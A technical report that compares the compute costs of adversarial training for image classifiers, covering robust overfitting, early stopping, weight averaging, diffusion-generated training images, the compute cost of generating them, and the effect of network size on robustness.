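Rice and colleagues trained networks on four datasets and tested them throughout training. Their CIFAR runs lasted 200 epochs, with ten attack steps of 2/255. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. The table shows robust accuracy under PGD, in per cent, converted from their error rates. It compares the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) with the average over the last five epochs. SVHN is a set of photographed house-number digits.

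| Dataset and training method | Radius | Best | Final | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, PGD | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 8/255 | 55.0 | 49.4 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet, PGD | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |

The ImageNet figures are less certain. Those runs started from a network that others had already trained, and their final accuracy had a standard deviation of nearly nine points.

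On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy jumped when the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, peaked shortly afterwards and then declined. The second half of the compute therefore reduced robust accuracy by 8.2 points. Clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6% over the same period, so clean accuracy alone would have given no reason to stop training.

Robust accuracy can decline before the learning rate drops, as it did on SVHN with a starting learning rate of 0.01. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared perturbation radii from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and found a much milder decline at 2/255.

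Beyond a certain number of passes over the same images, more compute lowers robustness. Wang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on the original CIFAR-10 images for 400 and for 800 epochs. The 400-epoch run peaked at epoch 86, with 54.57% accuracy under AutoAttack, and ended at 44.89%. The 800-epoch run peaked at epoch 88, with 53.13%, and ended at 44.58%. Doubling the budget therefore did not improve robustness, and 89% of the longer run's compute came after its peak (own calculation).

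### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which tracks robust accuracy on a small validation set and keeps the best checkpoint. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images for this. For their 18-layer network, the checkpoint chosen this way reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. Attacking 1,000 images with PGD-10 after every epoch adds about 2% to the training compute (own arithmetic). Early stopping saves far more compute than that if training ends soon after the peak, but saves none if the run continues to its planned end.

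Early stopping also changed how researchers judged newer training methods. The published robust accuracy of TRADES, 56.6% under a 20-step attack, came from an early checkpoint. With the same architecture and attack, Rice and colleagues reached 57.7% by stopping plain PGD training early. Both checkpoints were chosen using the test set, so both figures are slightly inflated. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match virtually all recent gains over PGD training, though their detailed comparison is with TRADES. Plain PGD training also takes less compute per image than TRADES.

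Other standard remedies did no better. When training ran to the end, cutout, which blanks out a patch of each image, gave 51.2%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images, gave 50.9%. Combining either one with early stopping did only about as well as early stopping alone.

*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) points out that the most robust checkpoint is often not the most accurate one on clean images, so early stopping can reduce clean accuracy. In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, the difference was only half a point.

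### Shorter learning-rate schedules

Since the peak tends to follow the drop in learning rate, an earlier drop can shorten the run. Rice and colleagues moved the drop from epoch 100 to epoch 60, and the best robust accuracy of the 18-layer network fell from 53.3% to 52.6%. If training stops shortly after the drop, the earlier drop saves nearly 40% of the compute for a loss of 0.7 points (own arithmetic). A drop at epoch 80 gave 53.1%, but one at epoch 90 gave 52.7%, so some of these differences are probably noise.

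A cyclic schedule, in which the learning rate rises and then falls to zero, can make the last checkpoint the best one. With FGSM, 50 cyclic epochs ended at 46.8%, slightly above the best checkpoint from 200 epochs with sudden learning-rate drops, using a quarter of the compute. Training for too few epochs left the network undertrained, while training for too many brought back robust overfitting.

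A smoother learning-rate schedule doesn't solve the problem by itself. Rice and colleagues tried gradual, linear, cosine and cyclic schedules with PGD training, and the best result from each was worse than the best from the schedule with a sudden drop. Stretching the cyclic schedule from 200 to 300 epochs worsened both its best and final results.

### Weight averaging and stronger augmentation

Early stopping and shorter schedules limit the waste, but they don't make more epochs useful. Combining weight averaging with stronger augmentation does. Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and updates it after every training step:

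$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

The averaged copy is used for prediction, and the decay rate τ sets how far back the average reaches. Updating the average takes about three operations per parameter, less than a millionth of the compute of a ten-step TRADES update on 512 images (own arithmetic), but the second copy needs extra memory.

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, tested averaging with several kinds of augmentation (random changes to the training images). They trained a WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES for 400 epochs, using early stopping throughout. "Crops" means the usual padding and random cropping, and CutMix replaces a patch of one image with a patch from another. The results are robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, under a mixture of attacks similar to AutoAttack.

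| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27 | 49.74 |
| Crops | 53.66 | 54.44 |
| CutMix | about 52.5 | 57.50 |

CutMix alone is no better than crops, and averaging adds less than a point to crops, but CutMix and averaging together add almost four points. I calculated the figure for CutMix without averaging from the reported gain for combining two networks.

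Rebuffi and colleagues explain this by comparing three snapshots of the same CutMix run. The snapshots had about the same robust accuracy but made different mistakes. Out of 10,000 test images, each snapshot got an average of 888 wrong that the other two got right. Averaging the weights works roughly like combining several networks' predictions. With crops, robust overfitting makes the later snapshots worse, so a long average includes weak networks. The best τ for crops was 0.9925, which averages over about 1.4 epochs, whereas CutMix kept improving as τ increased. Their standard setting of 0.999 covers about ten epochs (own arithmetic).

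Their explanation is that averaging helps most when robust accuracy stays level, but the first row of the table doesn't fit it well. Overfitting should be worst without augmentation, yet averaging added 7.5 points there. The best checkpoint may come early in that case, while the learning rate is still high and the weights are noisy, so averaging would provide some of the benefit of a learning-rate drop.

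Neither CutMix nor weight averaging adds noticeable compute per image, but benefiting from them takes a longer run. The averaged CutMix network was still gaining robust accuracy at the end of 400 epochs. With crops, a longer run gains little. Rebuffi and colleagues dropped the learning rate about two thirds of the way through their 400 epochs and reached 54.44%, while Wang and colleagues, who also averaged weights, had reached 54.57% by epoch 86. CutMix adds about three points for up to 4.7 times as many passes (own arithmetic). Whether that is a good use of compute depends on what a larger network or new images would add.

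The gain from CutMix also varies. With averaging in both cases, replacing crops with CutMix added 2.9 points on a WideResNet-70-16 but 1.8 on a ResNet-18, though it also lowered clean accuracy there by 2.6 points. It added 2.0 points on TinyImageNet and only 0.5 on SVHN, whose images often contain several digits, so pasting in a patch can make the label ambiguous.

Augmentation is also a limited substitute for new images. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, reports that the nearest real neighbours of augmented images were mostly in the training set. Images from an outside collection had neighbours spread across the training and test sets. This may be why Wang and colleagues saw no benefit from stronger augmentation once they had added a million generated images. CutMix scored 62.81%, compared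 with 63.35% for crops with flips.

### What causes robust overfitting

The most common explanation for the decline is a shortage of data. In the experiments of Rebuffi and colleagues, the decline disappeared when they added 500,000 outside images. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) varied the number of images while holding compute fixed, by training on subsets of CIFAR-10 and using proportionally more epochs for smaller subsets. Each doubling of the number of images added about five percentage points of certified robust accuracy, the share of test images for which a proof rules out any successful attack within the radius. Increasing only the compute helped much less, and the gains flattened out. Their networks get their robustness from constraints on each layer instead of from training on attacked images, so the size of the effect may not carry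 over to adversarial training.

Another explanation is label noise. An attacked image keeps the clean image's label even if the perturbation has made that label less certain, and a network that fits such labels too closely learns errors. Label noise would fit the milder decline at small radii. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that training on the predictions of a robustly trained teacher network, with suitable settings, reduces robust overfitting without new images, which is hard to explain by a shortage of images alone.

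Excess capacity is a weaker explanation for the drop in robust accuracy late in training. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their WideResNet, the best and final robust accuracy both improved, but the final accuracy was still seven points below the best.

More recent work has added explanations, but the question remains unsettled. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) attributes robust overfitting to training objectives that ignore the statistical error of a finite sample, which is close to the data-shortage view. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features* examines how networks use features that several classes share. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) links ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting to one behaviour, in which the network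 suddenly becomes highly confident about particular training images.

These explanations are compatible, and adding images can't distinguish them, because a network that sees each image once has little chance to memorise it, whether or not its label is noisy. The evidence that new images remove the decline is much stronger than the evidence for any particular mechanism, and it is what matters for a budget. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve.

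### Ten million samples, repeated or new

Training for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images processes 10 million samples. For a WideResNet-28-10 with PGD-10 and the plain loss, this takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs (own arithmetic). The same compute would cover one pass over 10 million distinct images. In Rice and colleagues' run, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% about halfway through and ended at 48.6%.

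The closest measured comparison, by Wang and colleagues, is twice as long. Both runs processed 20 million samples with a WideResNet-28-10. The run on the original images ended at 44.89% accuracy under AutoAttack. The other run drew four fifths of each batch from 20 million generated images and ended at 63.84%. By my calculation, it used each original image about 80 times and each generated image less than once on average.

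Early stopping narrows the gap from 19 points to about 9, because the run on the original images had reached 54.57% robust accuracy after 22% of its compute. Cutting the run with generated images from 800 epochs to 400 lowered its robust accuracy by 1.8 points. Halving it again, to 10 million samples, might lose another two or three points, leaving it at 61% to 62% (own estimate). That would still be about seven points above the best checkpoint from the original images, though this comparison excludes the compute needed to generate the new images.

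## What generated images add and what they cost

The generated images that outperform repeated original images on CIFAR-10 come from a model trained on those same originals. The usual training totals leave out the compute used to produce the generated images.

### Why robustness needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robustness can need far more examples than ordinary accuracy, even in a very simple problem. An "image" in their example is a list of d numbers,

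$$x = y\mu + \sigma z$$

where y is the label (+1 or −1), μ is an unknown vector of length √d, so that its entries are about 1 in size, and z is Gaussian noise. The noise level σ is a small constant times d^(1/4). When d is large, each number is mostly noise, but all d of them together identify the class.

One labelled example is enough for 99% accuracy on clean images. If an attacker may change each number by up to ε, the number of examples needed for 99% accuracy grows with the dimension:

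$$n_{\text{clean}} = 1, \qquad c_1\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n_{\text{robust}} \;\le\; c_2\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

The constants c₁ and c₂ don't depend on d or ε. The upper bound covers radii up to 1/4, except very small ones, for which a fixed number of examples is enough. The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, so none can close the gap.

A short calculation shows where the √d comes from (own derivation). The natural classifier averages yx over the n examples to get a vector w, then labels a new image by the sign of w·x. Each entry of w equals the matching entry of μ plus noise of about σ/√n. For a clean image of class +1, the score w·x is about d. The attacker can lower it by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of w, which is about 0.8εdσ/√n while the noise dominates. The label stays correct only if this reduction is less than d, which requires n > 0.64ε²σ²,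 and σ² grows as √d. Random noise in an image mostly cancels out over the d entries, but an attack pushes every entry in the harmful direction, so the small errors in w add up.

In this example, the amount of data needed quadruples when the radius doubles, and doubles when an image's height and width both double. The formula can't predict how many images CIFAR-10 needs, because real images are not two Gaussian clouds and the constants are unknown for them.

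Carmon and colleagues (2019) showed in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that the extra examples need no human labels. In the same Gaussian problem, an ordinary classifier trained on the few labelled examples can label the rest. Its occasional mistakes shorten the estimate of μ but hardly change the estimate's direction. Carmon and colleagues then added 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection, to CIFAR-10 and beat the best published robust accuracy by more than five points. The collection's owners later withdrew it because it contained offensive images, so a replacement became more valuable.

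### Making, labelling and mixing the images

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced the outside images with images from generators trained only on the original training set. Such a generator has no information that the classifier lacks, so its images can help only if they plausibly fill gaps between the originals, where the classifier would otherwise have no examples.

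Most later work uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. It makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing some of it at each of a series of sampling steps. The early model DDPM and its more efficient successor EDM are both diffusion models.

The generators in the 2021 experiments produced images without labels, so Gowal and colleagues trained an ordinary, non-robust classifier h to supply them. The robust classifier f then minimises a weighted sum of two adversarial losses:

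$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}\Big[\max_{\delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,h(x)\big)\Big]$$

In practice α is the share of real images in each batch. At α = 1 the formula reduces to ordinary adversarial training.

The labels for generated images don't have to be very accurate. The usual labelling classifier was right on 95.68% of CIFAR-10 test images, and a WideResNet-28-10 trained with its labels reached 60.73% robust accuracy. When Gowal and colleagues used a labeller that was right only 74.47% of the time, robust accuracy fell to 58.15%, still well above the 54.44% they got without generated images.

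Wang and colleagues removed the labelling step by using a version of EDM that takes a class as input, so an image generated as a "frog" already has that label. To make each set of one million images, they generated five million, scored them with an ordinary classifier, and kept the top fifth of each class. They did not filter larger sets. Real images made up 30% of each batch when the generated set had one million images, and 20% when it was larger.

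The best mix of real and generated images depends on the generator. With blurry images drawn from a Gaussian distribution fitted to each class, robust accuracy was highest when 80% of each batch was real. With DDPM, training on one million generated images alone worked better than training on the 50,000 real ones alone. Bartoldson and colleagues later trained a network only on generated images, using each one once, and reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, a point above Wang and colleagues' best run. So when the generator is good, real images are useful mainly for training it.

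### Image quality

The standard measure of a generator's quality, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the mean and spread of features that a fixed network, Inception, extracts from generated and real images. A lower FID means a closer match. Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 for 400 epochs with one million images from each of five generators. The five included VDVAE, BigGAN and StyleGAN2. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild images. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 each train against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones.

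| Source of the added images | FID | Robust accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.44 |
| Gaussian fitted to each class | 117.62 | 55.37 |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51 |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99 |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17 |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73 |

Even the Gaussian blurs added 0.9 points. Gowal and colleagues explain this with a theoretical result that a classifier of unlimited capacity needs only correct labels and some chance of training on every kind of realistic image. Under the same result, the generated images must follow the real distribution if the classifier's capacity is limited, as it is in real networks. This fits the much larger gains from better generators.

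StyleGAN2 is an exception to the pattern, since its FID is better than DDPM's but its images added 2.6 points less. FID can't detect copying, so a generator that reproduced the training set would score almost perfectly but add nothing (own example). A check of nearest neighbours gives weak evidence that StyleGAN2 did some copying. Of its images, 28.1% were closest to a training image and 27.2% to a test image, which Gowal and colleagues read as slight memorisation. The two shares were almost equal for DDPM.

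Within a single generator, FID is a better guide. Wang and colleagues varied the number of sampling steps in EDM and trained a WideResNet-28-10 on one million images from each setting:

| Sampling steps | FID | Accuracy under AutoAttack, % |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78 |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81 |
| 15 | 1.85 | 63.24 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35 |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03 |

Increasing the number of steps from five to ten raised robust accuracy by five points. Going to 20 steps added only another half point, and going to 40 slightly lowered both image quality and robustness. Labels also affect robustness independently of FID. Images generated without a class input at 20 steps had an FID of 1.96 but gave only 62.45% robust accuracy. Images generated with a class input at ten steps gave higher robust accuracy despite a worse FID. Bartoldson and colleagues later included FID in their fitted formulas.

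Better images can also replace longer training. Gowal and colleagues brought a WideResNet-28-10 to 63.38% with 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 epochs. Wang and colleagues matched that with one million filtered EDM images and 400 epochs, a fifth of the training compute.

Generated images sometimes help more because their generator was trained on more real data. On TinyImageNet, a WideResNet-28-10 had 21.56% robust accuracy without generated images. One million images from an EDM trained only on TinyImageNet raised this to 23.40%. The same number from an EDM trained on all of ImageNet, of which TinyImageNet is a small part, raised it to 31.30%. Most of the gain from the second generator therefore probably came from the extra real photographs it was trained on. The CIFAR-10 results don't have this problem, because those generators were trained only on CIFAR-10.

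### How many images are enough

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of generated images while training a WideResNet-28-10 for a fixed 400 epochs, or 20 million samples. The table's second column is this report's own calculation and assumes that 70% of the samples were generated. Accuracy is measured under AutoAttack and given in per cent.

| Generated images | Average uses of each | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
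|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 55.71 | 48.85 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 59.91 | 59.11 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 1 million | 14 | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 5 million | 2.8 | 64.05 | 64.05 |
| 10 million | 1.4 | 64.19 | 64.28 |
| 50 million | 0.3 | 64.53 | 64.51 |

The first 500,000 images added more than eight points to the best checkpoint and removed the late decline. The next 49.5 million added less than two points. Since every run used the same training compute, the table isolates the benefit of using new images instead of repeating old ones, which is small once each image appears fewer than about 30 times. Chance explains little of the difference, since five repeats of the one-million-image run had a standard deviation of 0.12 points. The filter may matter more than chance because it was applied to the million-image set but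 not to the larger ones, so the gain from one million to five million could understate the value of extra images.

Longer training needs more images, but not proportionally more. With 20 million generated images, final accuracy rose from 63.84% at 400 epochs to 67.10% at 1,600, and then only to 67.30% at 2,400. A separate 1,600-epoch run with 50 million images reached 67.17%. Using two and a half times as many images therefore made practically no difference for this network, even though it cut the average number of times each image appeared from 3.2 to 1.3 (own arithmetic).

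Wang and colleagues suggest that the network is too small to use the rest. Their WideResNet-70-16 reached 65.54% with one million images and 400 epochs, 67.92% with five million and 800 epochs, and 70.69% with 50 million and 2,000 epochs. Those figures don't show what the images alone contributed, because the longer runs also used two and five times the training compute. Gowal and colleagues also changed both the number of images and the training compute when they went from one million DDPM images to 100 million, and the same network improved from 63.58% to 66.10%.

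Gains on other datasets are similar. With one million generated images, the WideResNet-70-16 reached 38.69% on CIFAR-100, compared with 30.03% in earlier work without them. On SVHN, 50 million generated images and a longer run raised a WideResNet-28-10 from 56.83% to 64.01%.

### Features from inside the diffusion model

A diffusion model may be useful for more than its output. To remove noise from a picture of a horse, the network has to represent what the picture shows, and those internal representations, or features, can guide a classifier. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, tested this by adding a term to the training loss:

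$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} - \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}\big(g(c_{\hat{x}}),\, r_{x}\big)$$

The vector c holds the classifier's features for the attacked image, and r holds the diffusion model's features for the same image with a little random noise in place of the attack. A small network g maps between them, and "sim" is the cosine similarity. The diffusion model's weights stay fixed, and training rewards the classifier for keeping its features close to the diffusion model's under attack. After training, the diffusion model and g are no longer needed, so predictions take no extra compute.

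The table gives CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack, in per cent. ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches.

| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Without features | With features | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 200 | 55.27 | 57.71 | 2.44 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 63.35 | 64.09 | 0.74 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 67.31 | 67.86 | 0.55 |
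| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 500 | 66.41 | 67.68 | 1.27 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 2,000 | 71.31 | 72.03 | 0.72 |

Clean accuracy also rose, by 4.6 points without generated images and by about one point with them. The gains are modest, but extracting the features lengthened CIFAR training by only about 4%. With one million images, doubling the epochs without the features gave 63.96%, slightly less than 400 epochs with them.

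Huang and colleagues argue that diffusion features and generated images help in different ways. They counted the independent directions in feature space that a classifier needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. Generated images lowered the number from 14 to 11, while diffusion features raised it from 14 to 42 without generated images and from 11 to 15 with them. These results show that the networks differ in internal structure, but not that this difference causes the gain in robustness.

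The accuracy figures are more direct evidence. For the WideResNet-28-10, extra images had stopped helping by 20 million, but the features still added half a point. The features helped most when there were no generated images, which suggests that the two benefits overlap. A fair test would train the same network with neither, with each alone and with both. Huang and colleagues report all four cases on ImageNet, using four million generated images and networks pretrained on other real images. For ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, images alone added 4.9 points, features alone 2.4 and both together 7.0, nearly the sum of the separate gains. For the transformer ViT-B/16, the gains were 3.3, 1.3 and 3.9, so the features added about half as much when the images were also used (own arithmetic).

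The source of the features matters. When Huang and colleagues instead used features from a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images, the run with one million images fell to 62.62%, below the result with no feature term. On ImageNet, features from the image encoders DINOv3, MAE and CLIP made training collapse within a few epochs.

### Is generation really negligible?

Debenedetti and colleagues left image generation out of their FLOP totals because pretrained generators are freely available, generating the images takes negligible compute next to training, and many runs can share one set of images. Using a pretrained generator avoids the compute needed to train one, but running it still takes compute, and whether that amount is negligible depends on how often each image is used.

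Training a classifier with 79 million parameters on one image takes 7822 × 79 million, or about 6.2 × 10¹¹, FLOPs, which equals 27 forward passes. EDM's standard sampler runs the diffusion network twice in every step but the last, so 20 steps take 39 passes through that network. Judged only by the number of passes, generating an image takes a similar amount of compute to training on it once.

The 4% overhead that Huang and colleagues measured can be used to estimate roughly how many FLOPs it takes to generate an image (own estimate). Their features come from the first half of EDM's network. If the overhead is relative to a WideResNet-28-10 and comes from one pass through that half per image, the half pass takes about 11 billion FLOPs and a full pass about 23 billion. An image made in 20 steps then takes about 9 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, or 1.4 times what the 79-million-parameter network needs to train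 on it. The estimate assumes that FLOPs are proportional to running time and could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but not by enough to make the compute for generation negligible when each image is seen only once.

The table applies the estimate to several cases (own arithmetic).

| Training | Images generated | Generation as a share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 79-million-parameter network, 338 million images seen once | 338 million | about 140% |
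| WideResNet-28-10, 400 epochs, best million of five kept | 5 million | about 80% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 2,400 epochs | 20 million | about 50% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2,000 epochs | 50 million | about 20% |
| All the training runs of Bartoldson and colleagues | 490 million | about 3% |

The claim therefore holds for a research programme that reuses its images. Bartoldson and colleagues generated 490 million images for 238 training runs, so generation added very little compute per run. Researchers who download a released set, as Debenedetti and colleagues did with one million DDPM images, spend no compute on generation. Generating that set probably took a lot of compute. DDPM in its original form takes 1,000 steps per image, so a million images need a billion passes through its network, compared with 540 million passes through the classifier for 400 epochs of ten-step TRADES.

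The claim does not hold for a single run that needs its own images. Generation takes up the largest share of compute when the network is small or the attack is short, because both reduce the compute needed to train on each image but not the compute needed to generate it. The 79-million-parameter network in the first row has the same training budget as the WideResNet-70-16, but if all of its images were new, its total compute, including generation, would be about twice that of the larger network. A two-step attack lowers the training compute per image from 27 forward passes to 11, so generation compute would be about two and a half times as large relative to training compute.

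Reusing images is the easiest way to reduce the compute spent on generating them. For the WideResNet-28-10, showing each image about three times instead of once lost nothing measurable, and showing it 14 times lost about a point. Using ten sampling steps instead of 20 would halve the compute per image and lose about half a point. Filtering increases the compute per image, by a factor of five if one image in five is kept. Wang and colleagues reached 64.05% with all of their five million unfiltered images and 63.35% with the million they selected from a pool of that size, so a run that has already generated five million images has little reason to discard most of them.

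## When a larger model adds robustness

A WideResNet-28-10 had stopped gaining robustness from more generated images by the time it had 20 million, possibly because it was too small to use them. A larger network might use them, but it takes more compute for every attack step and weight update. Going from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 multiplies the compute per image by 7.4.

### The capacity argument

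A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. To classify the training images correctly, it only has to place each image in the right region, but to be robust, it has to place the whole ball of allowed perturbations around each image in that region. Mądry and colleagues argued that this can require a much more complicated boundary between regions, and so a network with more capacity, meaning the ability to represent complicated functions.

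Two-pixel images can show how a larger model adds robustness (own example). Suppose class A contains the images (0, 0) and (4, 0), and class B contains (2, 1). Since the radius limits each pixel separately, the ball around each image is a square. For any radius below 0.5, a straight line at height 0.5 separates the squares of the two classes. Between 0.5 and 1, the squares still don't overlap, but no straight line can separate them. The boundary has to bend under B's square, and the bend gets steeper as the radius grows. Above 1, the squares overlap, and no network of any size can be robust on all three images.

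Experiments are needed to show how complicated the boundary must be for real images. Mądry and colleagues started with an MNIST network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. On CIFAR-10, they compared a ResNet with a version ten times as wide. For a given training attack, larger networks had lower loss on attacked images, but because of robust overfitting, this better fit does not guarantee robustness on new images.

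Two early papers disputed the conclusion that larger networks are more robust. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) argues that the networks of Mądry and colleagues left some of their capacity unused, and that surplus capacity is a liability. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that adding filters helped against gradient-based attacks but not against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different optimisation method. On that account, larger networks only appear more robust because their smaller gradients mislead the attack. This was a reasonable concern in 2019, but larger adversarially trained networks have since also done better against AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients.

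Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, gave stronger evidence by training ResNets with 152 to 638 layers on ImageNet. They trained against 30-step PGD at a radius of 16/255, four times the usual radius, and tested against 2,000-step PGD. Robust accuracy rose from 42.2% at 152 layers to 44.6% at 338 and 46.7% at 638. In ordinary training, extra layers helped little beyond about 200. Each attack tried to make the model predict one randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier to resist than an attack that may cause any error, so these figures are not comparable with AutoAttack results.

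In the same experiments, adding depth and adding attack steps gave roughly similar returns on compute at this large radius. For the 152-layer network, increasing the number of attack steps K from 5 to 30 raised robust accuracy from 37.8% to 42.2% and multiplied the training compute by 4.8. Increasing the depth from 152 to 638 layers added another 4.5 points for about 4.2 times the compute (own arithmetic).

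### Depth, width, parameters and FLOPs

Doubling a network's depth roughly doubles its parameter count, while doubling its width (the number of filters in each layer) roughly quadruples it, because each layer then has twice as many inputs and outputs. For WideResNets, either parameters or FLOPs can measure size, since the two grow together.

That is not true across families. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, list two networks with 104 million parameters each, one of which takes 19.0 billion FLOPs per image and the other 25.7 billion. FLOPs can also change while the parameters stay the same. When Singh and colleagues tested their best two-step network on images of 256 × 256 pixels instead of 224 × 224, its robust accuracy rose from 56.1% to 57.3%, for about 31% more compute per prediction (own arithmetic). A training budget depends on the FLOPs,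 so comparing ImageNet networks by parameters alone can mislead. (Their counting software treats a multiplication and the following addition as one operation, so their figures need doubling to match the CIFAR-10 ones.)

For a given number of parameters, deeper networks seem to be slightly more robust than wider ones. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) compared a deeper WideResNet-46-15 with a wider WideResNet-28-20 on CIFAR-10. Both have about 146 million parameters (own arithmetic) and took about five hours to train. The deeper network was more robust by 0.96 points when trained on CIFAR-10 alone and by 0.66 points with 500,000 extra images. Those differences exceed the standard deviation of about 0.25 points across ten runs of a smaller network, but they come from one pair of designs.

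### Wider networks need a different loss weighting

Some of the apparent disadvantage of width may come from the loss. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) separate the two requirements for robust accuracy, which are that the network labels the clean image correctly and that no allowed perturbation changes its prediction. They use "perturbation stability" for the share of images whose prediction no allowed perturbation changes, whether or not it is correct. They then trained WideResNets of depth 34 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, varying the width and the weight β on the penalty for changed predictions. The table gives percentages under 20-step PGD.

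| β | Robust accuracy, width 5 | Robust accuracy, width 10 | Stability, width 5 | Stability, width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54.45 | 54.18 | 68.27 | 67.25 |
| 12 | 55.61 | 55.98 | 72.00 | 70.18 |
| 18 | 55.43 | 56.43 | 73.77 | 72.04 |

At β = 6, the usual setting, doubling the width quadruples the compute and adds no robustness. The wider network is slightly more accurate on clean images but less stable. With the best β for each width, the wider network is 0.8 points more robust. People often tune β on a small network and reuse it on a large one, which in this case would have reduced the large network's robustness by 2.25 points.

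Wu and colleagues explain the loss of stability through the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. An attack can raise the loss by at most the radius times the largest gradient it meets:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\big[L(x+\delta) - L(x)\big] \;\le\; \epsilon \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\nabla_x L(x+\delta)\|_1$$

They then prove that, in a fully connected network with m units in each of H layers, the gradient's length is at most of order √(mH) if the weights stay close to their starting values. This result is weaker than they claim, since the upper bound can grow with width even if the gradient doesn't. Their measurements are more convincing, because the wider WideResNets did have larger gradients during training.

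Trying six values of β on the width-10 network took 192 GPU hours. An alternative method tunes β on a very thin network, records the ratio between the two parts of the loss, and adjusts β on the wide network to keep that ratio. It reached 56.46% in 50 GPU hours, including the tuning, so there is little reason to run a full search.

### Size and architecture on ImageNet

The ImageNet comparisons involve several model families. Vision transformers (ViTs) use attention to relate an image's patches to one another. Swin is a transformer that works at several scales, XCiT mixes transformer and convolutional elements, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows features from transformers. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2023) trained several of these with the same recipe. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*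 (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) benchmarked 55 ImageNet models and found that adversarial training worked best on Swin.

Singh and colleagues also changed the stem, the first part of the network. They replaced the usual stem, which cuts the image into separate patches, with a few overlapping convolutions. This adds 3% to the FLOPs of a ConvNeXt-T and 8% to those of a ViT-S. The table uses their collected results, all measured under AutoAttack at 4/255.

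| Network | Trained by | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs per image (billions) | Epochs | Attack steps K | Robust accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal | 22.1 | 4.6 | 110 | 1 | 37.9 |
| XCiT-S12 | Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal | 26.0 | 4.8 | 110 | 1 | 41.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal | 28.6 | 4.5 | 110 | 1 | 44.4 |
| XCiT-L12 | Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal | 104.0 | 19.0 | 110 | 1 | 47.6 |
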